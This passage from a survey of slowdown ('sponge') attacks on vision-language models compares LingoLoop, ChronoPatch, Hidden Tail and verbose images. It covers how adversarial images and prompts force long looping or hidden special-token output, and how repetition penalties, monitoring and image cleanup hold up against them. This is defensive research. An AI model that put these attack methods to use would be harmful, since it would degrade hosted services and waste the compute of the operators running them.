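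Loops do seem to affect how long the output continues. LingoLoop made images with an output cap of 2,048 tokens, then tested them on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with higher caps. The table shows average output lengths on MS COCO photos, for which the model normally writes 68 tokens.

| Cap | Verbose images | LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 635 | 2,048 |
| 8K | 1,618 | 7,246 |
| 16K | 2,658 | 13,163 |
| 32K | 4,668 | 23,845 |

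In 2022, nobody could tell whether a caption cut off at 60 tokens would have ended soon after or continued indefinitely. These results give a partial answer for one larger model. Doubling the cap from 16K to 32K tokens lengthened LingoLoop's average output by about 10,700 tokens, or two thirds of the additional tokens allowed, so most answers that reached the 16K cap continued past it when allowed to. With verbose images, the increase was only 12% of the additional tokens allowed. Some loops ended on their own, including about a third of LingoLoop's by the highest cap.

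At these lengths, attention starts to add noticeable time. Based on the timings from *Small Talk, Big Impact* in the first section, writing 23,845 tokens would take about 620 seconds at the basic rate, plus another 94 seconds for attending to earlier tokens. Those timings come from a different model, so they only indicate the proportion.

LingoLoop also worked well under random sampling, which Gao and colleagues had seen as an obstacle for the 2022 attack. It averaged 1,007 to 1,011 tokens out of 1,024 at three settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. It was less successful on some other models, reaching 798 tokens on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 554 on InternVL3-8B.

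*An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* describes another attack, which first searches for a text prompt that makes the language model produce very long output, then alters the image until its encoded form resembles that prompt. Output was capped at 1,024 tokens, and the averages on four models were between 1,014 and 1,024.

### Seeing only the finished answer

The attack in *ChronoPatch* requires even less access than VLMInferSlow. The attacker sees only the finished answer and uses its length to guide the search.

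ChronoPatch also confines its changes to patches that cover at most 5% of the image but may differ sharply from the original, whereas the earlier attacks changed every pixel a little. It searches for these patches with a genetic algorithm, as sponge examples did. Each round tests 100 sets of patches and keeps the 32 that produce the longest answers. A later stage makes the patches fainter while keeping the answer above a chosen length.

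The researchers tested an older captioner, BLIP-Large, and three vision-language models, all with greedy decoding. They capped output at 512 tokens for BLIP-Large and 1,024 for the others. The table shows averages on MS COCO. The last two columns show the share of four-word sequences in an answer that already appeared earlier in that answer.

| Model | Clean length | Attacked length | Repetition, clean (%) | Repetition, attacked (%) |
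|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 22.7 | 29.9 | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 127 | 185 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 403 | 938 | 0.4 | 29.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 244 | 1,022 | 8.1 | 65.8 |

InternVL3's average is two tokens below the cap, so nearly every attacked answer must have reached it. BLIP-Large used about 6% of its available length.

The paper reports a 47.92% increase in output length for BLIP-Large on MS COCO, but its average lengths imply about 32%. Both figures are small. The mistake may be in the average lengths, because running time rose by 47.86%, which would be odd if the model wrote only 32% more tokens. The lengths and percentages also agree for BLIP-Large on the other two datasets, at 41% and 42%.

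The newer models were much easier to slow down in this test. Judging by the repetition figures, this may be because Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 often got stuck in loops, while BLIP-Large only wrote a slightly longer caption. This fits the earlier argument that networks trained on short captions tend not to repeat phrases. The support is weak, though, because a 30-token caption has little room for repetition, and the four models differ in size, training and almost everything else.

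### One attack with very different results

BLIP-Large's small increase seems to conflict with the 2024 results, in which verbose images made BLIP's captions 32 times as long. Several studies have since retested verbose images on the same family of models, and their results depend heavily on the test.

| Model | Source | Rounds | Decoding | Pixels the attack may change | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
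| BLIP | Gao and colleagues | 1,000 | Nucleus | All | 10 → 319 |
| BLIP | Wang and colleagues | 50 | Greedy | All | 125% longer |
| BLIP-Large | *ChronoPatch* | Not stated | Greedy | 5% | 22.7 → 23.4 |
| InstructBLIP | Gao and colleagues | 1,000 | Nucleus | All | 64 → 140 |
| InstructBLIP | *LingoLoop Attack* | 300 | Greedy | All | 86 → 332 |
| InstructBLIP | *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* | 5,000 | Greedy | All | 12 → 1,004 |

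Verbose images failed on BLIP-Large even though the attacker had the model's gradients, so limited access can't be the only reason for ChronoPatch's small effect. The most likely reason is that the changes were confined to 5% of the image, since an attack that can alter every pixel has far more ways to influence the encoder. BLIP-Large is also larger than the BLIP version tested in 2024. Greedy decoding probably matters less, because verbose images worked better on BLIP-2 with greedy decoding than with nucleus sampling.

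ChronoPatch may also have been able to produce longer captions than it reported. Its later stage searches for fainter patches and accepts any BLIP-Large caption at least 1.3 times the normal length. The reported average lengths imply almost exactly that increase, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they were measured before or after this stage.

In 2024, InstructBLIP looked the most resistant of the four models. With five times as many rounds, greedy decoding and a different request, the same attack made 98% of its answers longer than 1,000 tokens. Instruction tuning had not given the model much protection. It had looked safer than it was because the earlier test used a shorter search and random sampling.

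Gu and colleagues describe results in this field as often incomparable because studies report different quantities, such as milliseconds, joules and tokens. Here the growth ranges from 3% to more than 80-fold even though the attack, the model family and the measure are the same.

### The user's request

An attacker can test an image on a captioning network under the same conditions in which the victim will use it. A vision-language model also takes a written request, so unless the attacker writes that too, the image may be paired with a question that the attacker didn't use when searching for an effective image.

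LingoLoop tested attack images made with the question "What is shown in this image?" by asking Qwen2.5-VL-3B other questions about them. The original question had always produced the maximum output of 2,048 tokens. Four similar requests for a description produced 550 to 611 tokens, still at least four times the normal length. Four general-knowledge questions unrelated to the image, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, produced 129 to 209 tokens instead of 10 to 52. In the published example, the model named the right planet and then kept adding facts and hashtags.

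Zhang and colleagues designed the Hidden Tail attack to work with any request. For each image, they had a language model write a varied set of questions and recorded the target model's normal answers. The attack then alters the image so that the model gives its normal answer and then writes a long run of special tokens. These are control symbols, such as the one that marks the start of a text. Most software removes them before showing the answer, so the user gets an ordinary reply with a long delay.

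NICGSlowDown's captions in 2022 were so bad that any reader would notice, whereas Hidden Tail made most of its extra output invisible. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's average output from 80 to 1,543 tokens, of which only 160 were visible, and the average quality score was 4.75, compared with 4.72 for clean images. Verbose images reached 475 tokens on the same model, with a score of 4.08. The gap in quality between the two attacks was wider on Gemma 3, where Hidden Tail scored 3.68 and verbose images 1.59, compared with 4.09 for clean images.

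An attack can therefore lengthen the output without ruining the description. But this particular disguise should be easy to remove, because an operator can block such tokens in answers or stop the model after a few in a row. The attack may also need larger changes to the image, since its effect was comparatively weak when Ni and colleagues reran it with a limit of 8 brightness steps.

Ni and colleagues let the attacker write the prompt as well as alter the image. Their search alternates between using gradients to change the image and lengthening the prompt, up to 200 words, with phrases from the model's own answers. With nucleus sampling and a cap of 512 tokens, running time rose by a factor of 36.6 on BLIP-2 and 4.6 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used the 2022 attack as a baseline, running it for 1,000 rounds and their own for 200. They report larger increases from their attack than from any other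 they compared directly.

The gap between the two models is partly due to BLIP-2's very short normal answers, which leave more room for growth under the same cap. An attacker who controls the prompt could simply ask for a very long description, but Ni and colleagues found that changing both the image and the prompt had a greater effect than using a neutral 200-word prompt or changing either one alone.

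### Model size and commercial services

ChronoPatch tested its attack on four sizes of Qwen3-VL to see whether larger models resist it better. The table shows how much longer the answers became, how many queries the search needed on average to find an answer that reached the cap, and how often 500 queries were enough.

| Parameters | Increase in length (%) | Queries needed | Success within 500 queries (%) |
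|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 183 | 312 | 92 |
| 4 billion | 172 | 461 | 82 |
| 8 billion | 133 | 794 | 69 |
| 32 billion | 110 | 1,093 | 36 |

The 1,024-token cap limits the percentage increase in output length. A model that already writes 450 tokens can't write more than 128% more, so query counts are a better measure of resistance. The attack needed about three and a half times as many queries for the largest model as for the smallest, but it still more than doubled the largest model's output.

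These searches themselves use many tokens. On the 8-billion-parameter model, 794 queries at the normal answer length would come to about 320,000 tokens, while each later use of the finished image adds about 535. The attacker would have to submit the image about 600 times before the extra tokens matched those from the search. In a black-box attack, however, the service also runs the model for the search queries, so the attacker's concerns are the fees for those queries and how soon someone notices them.

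The researchers also tested three commercial services, whose models came out between August 2025 and the first half of 2026, using at most 500 queries on each. Answers became 37.6% to 81.5% longer and took 1.82 to 2.29 times as long to arrive. This is direct evidence that such an attack can slow a hosted model whose internals the attacker can't see. The effect was much weaker than on InternVL3 and far below the sixfold growth of 2022.

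The delays are hard to interpret. By the formula T = a + bN, waiting time should increase by a smaller percentage than the number of tokens. Yet the service with the smallest increase in length, 37.6%, had the largest increase in delay, 129%. Network traffic, queues or other processing must have contributed. The paper doesn't give the number of images tested on each service, but the number was probably small because there were so few queries.

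Attack images made on one model have had modest effects on other, large models. LingoLoop images made on Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the output of the 32-billion-parameter version from 195 to 357 tokens, but random noise alone raised it to 231. Images made on InternVL3-8B, which has a different design, raised it from 191 to 288. On two commercial models, images made on Qwen2.5-VL-7B increased word counts by 23% and 31%, apparently compared with verbose images rather than clean ones.

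### Repetition penalties and other defences

Unlike the 2022 experiments, the newer studies included defences. A repetition penalty was the obvious candidate because so many of the long answers are repetitive.

*ChronoPatch* applied a fairly strong penalty of 1.2 to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images for each of two models. The penalty shortened answers to the attacked images by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3. If these images behaved like those in the main test, Qwen3-VL would still have written about 510 tokens, compared with its normal 403, and InternVL3 about 345, compared with its normal 244.

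The penalty also changed 94 of the 100 clean answers (those given without an attack) on Qwen3-VL and 51 on InternVL3. On average, the clean answers became 4% shorter on Qwen3-VL and 7% longer on InternVL3. The paper doesn't report whether they got worse, which an operator would want to know before changing so many of them to stop a rare attack.

Milder repetition penalties did not stop LingoLoop. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a default penalty of 1.05, and when the researchers raised it to 1.15, every attacked answer still reached 1,024 tokens. LingoLoop lowers the end token's probability directly, so a penalty that breaks one loop may only make the model start another sentence. ChronoPatch found its images on models with no repetition penalty, so its loops may have been easier to break.

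A rule against repetition can help an attack that doesn't depend on loops. When the researchers applied a stricter rule, which forbade the model to use any pair of consecutive tokens twice, its normal answers grew from 68 to 207 tokens, presumably because it had to find roundabout wording. Verbose images, which had produced 328 tokens under the default settings, now reached the cap every time.

Stopping an answer once it becomes repetitive doesn't change ordinary wording. A rule tested in the ChronoPatch paper ended generation when at least 30% of the four-token sequences in the last 128 tokens were repeats. The rule cut off 29 of 100 attacked answers on Qwen3-VL and 26 on InternVL3, reducing average length by 27% and 36% respectively. The 36% reduction doesn't fit the main results, because cutting 26 answers short can't remove 36% of the tokens if all 100 are about equally long. The rule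 missed most of the attacked answers on both models, and the paper doesn't report how many clean answers it cut off.

Monitoring the hidden states had a similar weakness. The LingoLoop paper tested this on 50 clean and 50 attacked images, flagging answers whose hidden states were unusually small. A strict threshold caught 38% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean images. A looser threshold caught 88% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 58% of the clean images. Two models built to detect unsafe content flagged none of the 50 attacked answers they were given, which is unsurprising, since a repetitive image description isn't the kind of harm they check for.

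Cleaning up the image weakened ChronoPatch but didn't stop it. Without any cleanup, the attack made Qwen3-VL's answers 111% longer in this test. JPEG compression reduced the increase to 59%, blurring to 56%, and random resizing and padding to 68%. Rounding the colour values to fewer levels worked best, reducing it to 45%. The same kind of rounding hardly affected VLMInferSlow on Flamingo, where the increase fell from 128% to 124%. Neither study tested an attacker who prepared the image with the defence in mind.
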